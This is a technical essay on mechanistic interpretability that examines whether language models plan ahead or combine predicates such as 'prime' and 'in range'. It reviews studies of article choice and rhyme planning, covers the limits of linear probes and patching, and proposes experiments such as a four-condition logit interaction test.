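To avoid the 4 in "between 48 and 58", a model has to account for a digit it hasn't written yet. Choosing between "a" and "an" poses a similar problem. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the article depends on the later word "accountant". The model with 14 billion parameters wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it, but the two smallest models always wrote "a".

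In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and helped to raise the probability of "an". When the researchers switched off such features, "an" became less likely where it was correct. Multiplying the features by five where a model had failed made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, probably because models write the more common article by default.

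Another of their tasks was to continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1". Models below 14 billion parameters could work out the answer but still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". A model that writes numbers one digit at a time might likewise identify 53 but still begin with a 4.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found a similar effect in all 23 open models they tested, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated the difference between its average activity on questions with one answer and on questions with another, then added this vector at the end of a question. This changed the noun in the answer and shifted the choice between "a" and "an" before it.

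Choosing the first digit of a number should be easier for a model than choosing an article such as "a" or "an", because the digit is part of the answer. A vector for 53 could directly raise the logit of "5". For articles, Hanna and Ameisen found that the planned word's direct effect was too weak to explain the model's choice, which also relied on intermediate features.

### Planning the end of a rhyming line

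In the carrot couplet that Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rhyming word was several words away. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts two ways a model can reach such a word. It can improvise, choosing each word in turn and looking for a rhyme at the end, or it can pick the last word in advance and write a line that ends with it.

The interventions support the planning explanation. The model normally ended its line with "like a starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, it wrote "a powerful habit" instead. The "rabbit" features had also made a comparison more likely, which is why the original line contained "like". The researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the line ended with that word in 70% of cases. In a poem about rain, for instance, the new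 line described the world as wet and green.

These results show that a model can write towards a specific future word, but not that it checked whether the word would make sense, because no intervention changed the influence of "carrot". "Green" did not rhyme in the rain poem, but the model made it fit by choosing suitable words before it. A poem can therefore come to make sense after its last word is fixed. The prime query has no words between the prompt and the number, so the model cannot make 27 correct in this way.

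### Couplets in open models

Open models respond to similar interventions, but most of them seem to keep the rhyme in a different place. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme word. They then replaced the vector there with one from a poem with a different rhyme. This had a large effect only in Gemma 3 27B, which switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time (95% interval 48% to 78%). In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the replacement had almost no effect at the line break but worked at the last word of the first line.

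In Gemma 3 27B, five attention heads carry most of the information from that last word to the line break. Changing only this route switched the rhyme 57% of the time. The patching results come from only five pairs of poems. Maar and colleagues used more poems and got a similar result. They found strong effects at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Most of these models may therefore be representing a condition, such as "rhymes with *fright*", rather than a chosen word. Hanna and Ameisen traced such a process in Qwen3 14B. Near the end of the second line, the model attends back to the end of the first, retrieves the required sound and makes words with that sound more likely. In the prime query, the equivalent would be a head at the colon that fetches "prime" without any earlier layer having proposed 29.

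The studies reached different conclusions about whether open models prepare for a rhyme when they write the words before it. Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second line, then had the models complete what was left. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have made that rhyme more likely. Hanna and Ameisen steered Qwen3 models towards new rhymes, and the larger models ended on the new rhyme about 40% of the time. However, the words the models wrote under steering led to the new rhyme no more often than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the models while they chose the last word, which may have hidden a small effect of the preceding words.

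Rhyme could also be a special case. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) looked for similar planning features in small open models and found usable ones for rhyme but not for code or cooking. It suggests that poems and nursery rhymes are common enough on the web for models to develop dedicated features for rhyming sounds. The result is a reason not to assume that models plan numbers as they plan rhymes, though they may still plan in areas where the search found no usable features.

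### Ranges with no prime

There is no prime between 114 and 126, but the primes 113 and 127 lie just outside the range. The five accounts make different predictions about what a model will do.

| Account | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|
| Additive combination | The model names a number that meets one condition, such as 113 or 127. |
| Joint unit | No unit for this exact range fires, or a unit for a wider range fires and produces 113 or 127. |
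| Filtering by attention | If the prompt lists candidates, a head still attends to one or more of them, because its weights must add up to 1. |
| Lookup | The model returns a neighbouring prime, unless it has also stored the fact that this gap contains none. |
| Propose and test | The model suppresses every candidate, which lets words such as "There is no" win. |

In an additive model, a range test with gradual edges would add a little to the scores of 113 and 127, giving them an advantage over more distant primes. A model with an incomplete sieve would instead choose a composite number inside the range. Of the eleven numbers there, only 119 (7 × 17) and 121 (11 × 11) pass the checks for 2, 3 and 5, and only 121 passes if the model also checks for 7. Wrong answers could therefore show which divisors a model checks.

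For a model to say that there is no answer, a word such as "None" must get a higher logit than any number. An additive model could achieve this with a fixed threshold, as in the test for divisibility by 6. Suppose each predicate adds *s* to a number's logit and "None" always gets 1.5*s*, so that only a number meeting both conditions can beat it. But among the numbers from 0 to 999, there are 168 primes outside the range and 11 composites inside it. "None" is more probable than these 179 numbers together only if

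$$e^{1.5s} > 179\,e^{s}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad s > 2\ln 179 \approx 10.4$$

If "None" had less support than this, greedy decoding would still choose it, but sampling would usually produce a wrong number. Ending the prompt with "Answer:" may make a wrong number more likely by favouring numbers over words.

*PhantomBench* (2026) tested other requests that have no correct answer by asking models about terms and entities that don't exist. Gemma 3 made something up in 73.3% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 7.3%, so behaviour on a prime-free range could also differ greatly between models. The models went wrong 33.4% of the time when asked what a non-existent concept meant, but 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. By analogy, a model might correctly say "No" to "Is there a prime between 114 and 126?" and still answer 113 when told to name one. This would also fit Sharma and colleagues'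 finding that disabling filter heads hardly affected questions about whether a list contained a matching item.

*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) covers programming tasks that no code can solve. One failure it distinguishes is quietly dropping a constraint and solving an easier task. A model that answered 113 would be dropping the range in this way, while a model that answered 119 might have dropped "prime" or mistaken 119 for a prime. Neither benchmark tests number ranges, so they don't show which of these mistakes a model would make or how often.

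## Experiments that could tell these accounts apart

All five accounts can end in the answer 29, so researchers can't tell which is right from the answer alone. They have to examine the model's internal vectors, change them, or vary the prompt. Probes are the easiest method to apply, but they do little to distinguish the accounts.

### What a probe can read without the model computing it

Suppose a prompt asks the question first and then lists some numbers. Suppose also that the vector at each number contains two signals, *a* for "prime" and *b* for "in the range", each equal to 1 or 0. A probe for "prime and in range" can then calculate

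$$a + b - 1.5$$

and call the number a match if the result is above zero. The result is 0.5 for 29, −0.5 for 23 and 27, and −1.5 for 33, so the probe is always right. But the threshold that turns the sum into an "and" belongs to the probe. The model may never combine the two signals at all, and a model with a joint unit would give the probe the same perfect score.

Primality has the same problem. If a number's vector contains the sieve's divisibility signals for 2, 3 and 5, a linear probe can calculate

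$$0.5 - D_2(n) - D_3(n) - D_5(n)$$

which is positive for exactly the numbers that the single-neuron sieve accepts. Since the remainders for 2, 3 and 5 are readable from Llama-3-8B's embeddings, as *Convergent Evolution* found, a probe for "prime" might succeed there before the first layer has done anything. This assumes that each signal has about the same strength whenever it is present, which accurate remainder probes suggest but don't guarantee.

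Testing only numbers that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 rules out a probe that relies on the last digit, but not one that infers primality from remainders. The numbers 49, 77 and 91 would be a better test. Llama-3-8B's embeddings show no readable remainder after division by 7, so a probe that combines the other remainders should classify all three as prime. A probe that reads a stored "prime" fact should classify them as composite, provided the researchers keep them out of its training data. Three numbers are too few for a firm result, but many composites between 100 and 999 also have no factor of 2, 3 or 5 and could be added to the test.

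Another approach is to trace where a probe's score comes from. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) did this with a form of circuit tracing. Two first-layer features accounted for most of a toxicity probe's signal, and the most informative features for a truthfulness probe detected falsehoods. A "prime" probe might likewise depend on features for even numbers and multiples of 5, and classify a number as prime when none of them is active.

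### Exclusive-or as a harder test

Exclusive-or, or XOR, is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. For the prime query it is true of 23 and 27, and false of 29 and 33. A linear probe can't compute it from two separate signals, because any linear score *f* satisfies

$$f(1,1) + f(0,0) = f(1,0) + f(0,1)$$

The probe would need both scores on the right to be positive and both on the left to be negative, which is impossible. It can get at most three of the four cases right, which is 75% accuracy if the cases are equally common. If a probe does better than that on new data, the vectors must contain more than the sum of a "prime" part and a "range" part.

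In 2024, the forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* reported that probes on LLaMA-2-13B can often detect the XOR of two features, meaning that exactly one of them is present. The post used true and false statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated, and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. Probes at the final full stop could detect almost perfectly whether a statement either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. The model has no obvious use for this combination. When the model's weights were shuffled, probes could still read each feature separately but not the XOR, so training must have contributed something.

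Some replications were less successful. One commenter used a different model and 100,000 product reviews, and got above 90% accuracy on each feature but no more than 75% on the XOR. Another group tested Pythia-70m and exceeded 75% on the XOR only in the last layer, and only at one point in training. The original datasets were also small, with 1,500 statements each for vectors of 5,120 dimensions. The author's split also left the training and test statements dependent on each other.

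The participants did not settle why probes can read XORs. One proposal was interference. If the same attention heads carry both features, a head that fetches one has less attention left for the other, so the vector for "prime" would differ slightly depending on whether the number is in range. A small but consistent difference is enough for a probe to detect. Others thought models compute some XORs because they are useful, for instance to work out the effect of "not".

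They also discussed why ordinary probes generalise at all if XORs are so easy to read. Suppose researchers train a "prime" probe only on numbers in the range. There, "prime" and "exactly one of prime and in range" are opposites, so the probe could learn to rely on both equally, with opposite signs. Outside the range the two agree, so their effects would cancel and the probe would do no better than chance. In the post's experiments, a truth probe trained on "Alice" statements worked well on "Bob" statements, though one trained on plain statements did worse on negated ones. The most widely shared explanation was that XORs account for less of the variation in the vectors than the basic features do, so probes rely on them less.

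*Compressed Computation* shows how an XOR can become readable as a by-product. Its small network learned to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, and in nearly every neuron, each input had a weight of about 0.1 or −0.25. For any pair of inputs, these neurons fall into four groups. Both weights are positive in group A, only one is positive in B1, only the other is positive in B2, and both are negative in C. With a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs active, the groups respond as follows.

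| First input | Second input | A | B1 | B2 | C | "And" readout | XOR readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The "and" readout is 4(A + C − B1 − B2). The same neurons also give the XOR, as (B1 + B2 − 2C)/0.15, although the training didn't require it. A successful XOR probe is therefore evidence that a nonlinear layer has mixed the two predicates, but it doesn't show that the model uses either their XOR or their "and".

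The network stopped learning this circuit when too many inputs were active at once. With about ten or more of the 100 inputs active, it tended to learn simpler solutions, including one that just adds the two inputs. A language model might likewise combine predicates less strictly when a prompt activates many features.

### Two studies of what probes show

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that it mostly is not. They show that a linear probe can read almost any smooth quantity from any sufficiently rich set of features, even random ones. In a simulation, they transformed two hidden numbers into many wavelike inputs and passed these through a small network. With about 100 neurons, a probe recovered the hidden numbers almost perfectly, whether or not they had trained the network.

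They propose running the prediction in reverse as well. If *z* is the list of properties and *f* the network's vector, one fits the best linear prediction of *f* from *z* and measures how much of the variation in *f* it explains:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f - Wz - \mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f - \mathbb{E}f\rVert^2}$$

In the simulation, this value was about 0.2 for the untrained network and 0.99 for one trained with a penalty on large weights. For a network trained without the penalty, it was 0.78 at a width of 1,024, although the ordinary probe was just as accurate. The other two checks test whether the properties account for the main directions of variation and whether a probe still works when conditions change.

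The real networks they tested were vision models. For example, an ordinary probe on DINOv3's vectors could explain 88% of the variation in the positions of people and animals in drawings. The positions explained only 18% of the variation in the vectors, compared with 2% for an untrained copy of the model. When the researchers trained a probe on one drawing style and tested it on another, its average correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65.

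The reverse measure would need care in the prime query, because a single yes-or-no property such as "prime" is likely to explain very little of a language model's vector, even if the model depends on it. Kutluozen and colleagues also warn that a property laid out along a curve scores low, which may matter here because numbers in Llama lie partly on circles. It is more practical to change the conditions and check whether a "prime" probe trained on one wording of the query still works on another, as it should.

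*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests a stricter kind of change, in which familiar features appear in new combinations. In one example, the training data pairs feature 1 with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3, but never feature 1 with feature 3. A probe for feature 1 can do well on this data by partly tracking feature 2, but it fails when feature 1 appears with feature 3.

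The risk is greater when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite a result for a million features, with 100 active at once. A suitable nonlinear method can recover them from about 920 dimensions, while a linear method requires about 20,000. Many language models have around 4,000 dimensions.

In tests on artificial data with up to 500 features, linear probes were about 83% accurate on new combinations. Sparse coding, which searches for a small set of active features separately for each vector, reached 92%, and about 97% with the true feature directions. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over probes on the raw vectors. They fell short mainly because they had learned the wrong directions, and a slower search with the same directions did not help.

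On real vectors from Gemma 2 2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8% over eight text-classification datasets, close to linear probes at 95.6% and sparse autoencoders at 94.6%. But those datasets contain no deliberately withheld combinations, and the researchers say no public natural-language benchmark does.

A benchmark that holds out a combination of predicates would be easy to build from number queries. The training prompts could ask for primes in low ranges and for even numbers in both low and high ranges, and the test prompts could ask for primes in high ranges. If a linear probe trained to detect requests for primes still works on the test prompts, it probably isn't detecting low ranges instead. If it fails, the model may still represent the predicate in a form that a linear probe can't isolate.

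### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on random labels and comparing the two. The difference is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

For the prime query, one could pick 25 numbers below 100 at random and call them "special". If a probe is 97% accurate for "prime" and 95% accurate for "special", it has mostly learned to recognise individual numbers. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that when selectivity, the gap between these two accuracies, is low, one can't tell whether the probe used the property or something irrelevant. In Hewitt and Liang's tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than MLP probes of similar accuracy.

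Control tasks rely on the assumption that the model's vectors contain nothing that helps with random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its prompt-based probe recovered random tags for words with 74% accuracy, only about 20 points below its accuracy on real tags. This made it the least selective probe in the study by this measure, although the study's other tests had suggested the opposite. Llama's number embeddings would cause a similar problem. They identify each number so precisely that a probe could learn any labels for numbers it has seen. Testing on numbers left out of training avoids this, because a probe can't predict a random label for a new number.

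A more targeted control shuffles the real labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which vectors from a written chain of reasoning would lead a model to the right answer when patched in. Vectors from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. To account for this, the control shuffled labels only among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes still did better than their controls, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

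In the prime query, researchers could shuffle the labels "prime" and "composite" among numbers with the same last digit. A probe that uses only the last digit would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones, so a probe that does better on the real labels must be using other information.

Another option is to test for primality without training a probe. Sharma and colleagues took the query vector that a filter head produces when a prompt asks for a certain kind of object, and compared it with the keys that the same head computes for other words. Assigning each object to the kind whose query matched it best classified 238 objects into 16 kinds with good accuracy. One could collect a "prime" query from list prompts and compute its match with every number below 100. If 29 matched better than 27, and 97 better than 91, this would be stronger evidence than a trained probe could give,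 because the head uses this query and these keys.

### How interventions can mislead

Patching can transfer the answer instead of the predicate. Sharma and colleagues found that copying the vectors at the last two tokens transfers the predicate in early layers but the final answer in later ones. If the source prompt asks for a prime between 24 and 30 and the destination prompt asks for a square in the same range, a successful patch gives 29 whether it transferred the predicate or the answer.

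Giving the source and destination prompts different ranges can help show whether a patch carries only the predicate "prime" or the finished answer. Suppose the source prompt's answer is 29, and the destination prompt asks for a square between 62 and 70, which is 64. If the patch carries only "prime", the answer should change to 67, the only prime in that range. If it carries the finished answer, the model should output 29. A patch that carries both "prime" and the source range would also produce 29, so researchers would have to check whether the token 29 already stands out at that layer.

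Backup components can hide how much a head matters. Suppose a head normally adds 2 to the lead of 29 over 27, and another component adds 1.5 more than usual when that head is missing. Ablating the head then lowers the lead by only 0.5, so the head looks unimportant. If two components are each strong enough to produce the answer alone, the model still gives that answer when either one is removed, and restoring either one in a damaged run is enough to recover it. Removing the two components separately and then together would reveal this redundancy.

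Attribution graphs put whatever part of the MLP layers' output the features fail to reproduce into an unexplained error term, a weakness that affects these accounts in particular. Suppose the model contains a joint unit that outputs 1 when both *a* and *b* are 1 and 0 otherwise, and the substitute features capture only the best-fitting sum. If the four combinations of *a* and *b* are equally common, that sum is 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* − 0.25, and the rest of the unit's output goes into the error term.

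| *a* | *b* | Joint unit | Best-fitting sum | Error term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

If the model combines "is prime" and "lies in this range" in one unit, an attribution graph built from linear features would still show each predicate adding support separately, and everything that makes the unit an "and" would be in the error term. Real graphs can avoid this because their features are nonlinear and can represent a joint unit directly. But a graph with large error terms can't rule out joint units.

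### A proposed four-condition test

The following experiment is a proposal, not a published result. It compares four prompts, which ask for both predicates, for each one alone, and for neither:

- **Both:** "Name a prime number between 24 and 30. Answer:"
- **Prime only:** "Name a prime number between 10 and 99. Answer:"
- **Range only:** "Name a whole number between 24 and 30. Answer:"
- **Neither:** "Name a whole number between 10 and 99. Answer:"

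For each prompt, let *L* be the logit of 29 minus the logit of a fixed token that satisfies neither predicate, such as 68. The interaction is

$$I = L(\text{both}) - L(\text{prime only}) - L(\text{range only}) + L(\text{neither})$$

Suppose 29 initially leads 68 by 1, "prime" adds 4 to that lead, and the range adds 5. In an additive model, the two contributions cancel out of the formula. If a joint unit adds another 3 only when both predicates are present, that 3 does not cancel.

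| Prompt | *L*, additive | *L*, with a joint unit |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 13 |
| Prime only | 5 | 5 |
| Range only | 6 | 6 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| **Interaction** | **0** | **3** |

The test has to use logits, because with probabilities the predicates would appear to interact even in a perfectly additive model. In the earlier example with the numbers from 0 to 99 and a support of 4 from each predicate, 29 has a probability of 0.65 with both predicates, 0.04 with "prime" alone, 0.15 with the range alone and 0.01 with neither. The same formula gives 0.47 for these probabilities, but 0 for the logits. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so outsiders could run the test on a closed model that reports log-probabilities for both tokens.

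The same calculation for 27 could help to identify the propose-and-test account. Suppose 27 also starts with a lead of 1 and the range adds 5, so *L* is 6 with the range alone. If a later check lowers 27 by 6 after the model has proposed it as a prime, *L* is 0 with both predicates. With "prime" alone, *L* stays near 1 because 27 is one of 90 possible numbers and the model is unlikely to propose it. The interaction is 0 − 1 − 6 + 1 = −6. If "prime" instead lowers every composite by the same amount, the interaction is 0.

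The choice of fixed token matters more when the prompt lists the candidates. Suppose the list is 23, 27, 29 and 33, and the single head from the earlier example, whose query adds the two predicates, raises each number's logit by ten times that number's attention weight. The logit of 29 then rises by 9.1, 4.8, 4.8 and 2.5 on the four prompts. The interaction is about 2 when measured against a number outside the list, but exactly 0 when measured against 33, because the attention that 33 loses offsets it. With one head for each predicate, the interaction is 0 whichever number is the fixed token, so only a fixed token outside the list can distinguish the two arrangements.

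Normalisation can make an additive model appear to have an interaction. Before the model calculates logits, it divides the final vector by a measure of the vector's size. Suppose this vector is 10% longer on the two single-predicate prompts. Their values of *L* shrink from 5 and 6 to 4.5 and 5.5, and the interaction rises from 0 to 1 even though the model has no joint unit. If only the vector for "both" is 10% longer, the interaction is −0.9. Using the same divisor for all four prompts removes this effect at the output, but most models also normalise before every layer, which can change what the layers compute.

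Wording can also affect the result. If the "prime only" prompt dropped the range, it would be shorter and would no longer contain "30", a number that may itself make 29 more likely. The wide range keeps the prompts almost identical, and the formula cancels whatever each phrase does by itself. It does not cancel the effects of a particular pair of phrases, such as a memorised sentence about the primes between 20 and 30. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with other ranges that contain a single prime, such as 32 to 40 (37), 48 to 58 (53) and 62 to 70 (67). They could also replace "prime" with "natural". Because "natural" means nearly the same as "whole", any interactions that remain show how large a value can arise by accident.

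With a shared divisor, the total interaction is the sum of the interactions of the individual heads and neurons. A component that responds to only one predicate contributes nothing, so the earliest component with a clear interaction suggests where the model combines the two. A total near zero is weaker evidence, because predicates that compete for the same head's attention, as in the interference proposal, could produce a negative interaction that cancels the positive interaction of a joint unit elsewhere.

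### What each account predicts

Other tests change the prompt or disable parts of the model. In the table, the "even" query has two correct answers, 26 and 28. Raising the upper bound from 30 to 32 in the prime query makes 31 correct as well as 29. The unfamiliar predicate is invented. A number is "dax" if it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 9, so 29 is the only dax number between 24 and 30. The row for filtering by attention is based on a prompt that lists suitable candidates before the question.

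| Account | Near-miss errors | "Prime" becomes "even" | Upper bound rises to 32 | Filter heads disabled | "Prime" becomes "dax" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive combination | Numbers meeting one condition, such as 23 or 27 | Support from the range stays; 26 and 28 rise | 31 gains support | Little change | In-range numbers lead if "dax" adds nothing |
| Joint unit | The answer for a similar range | A different unit has to fire | 31 appears only if another unit fires | Little change | Fails, unless units test each candidate |
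| Filtering by attention | Listed numbers meeting one condition | Attention moves to a listed even number | Attention spreads to 31 | Accuracy collapses | Fails unless the items' vectors already show the remainder |
| Lookup | A neighbouring prime | A different stored list has to take over | May stay at 29 | Little change | Fails |
| Propose and test | An in-range composite that passes the check, such as 27 | Similar candidates appear, but the check rejects odd ones | 31 joins the candidates | Little change | In-range numbers appear, and none is rejected |

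The clearest prediction is that disabling the filter heads should lower accuracy on number lists, especially in multiple-choice prompts. When Sharma and colleagues disabled the 45 heads they had found for that format, accuracy fell from 100% to 0.4%, a larger drop than when the model had to name the item. If accuracy on number lists did not fall, the model might be using different heads for numbers, so researchers should first repeat the search for filter heads using numerical predicates.

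Moving a bound works best in small steps. An additive model should gradually increase its support for 31 as the upper bound passes that number, whereas a joint unit for a fixed range should leave the answer unchanged and then switch it suddenly. Lowering the upper bound would also reveal a model that relies only on a stored fact such as "29 is the next prime after 24", because it would still answer 29 for "between 24 and 28", a range with no prime.

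Failure on "dax" would be ambiguous, because the model may be unable to work out the property at all. Researchers should first ask the model whether single numbers are dax, and use only the numbers it judges correctly. They could also combine familiar predicates in unusual ways, such as asking for a multiple of 13 between 24 and 30, which is 26. The model has probably seen each condition many times but seldom both together, so a stored answer is less likely. Such pairs also suit the four-condition test best, because a positive interaction would suggest a joint unit more than lookup.
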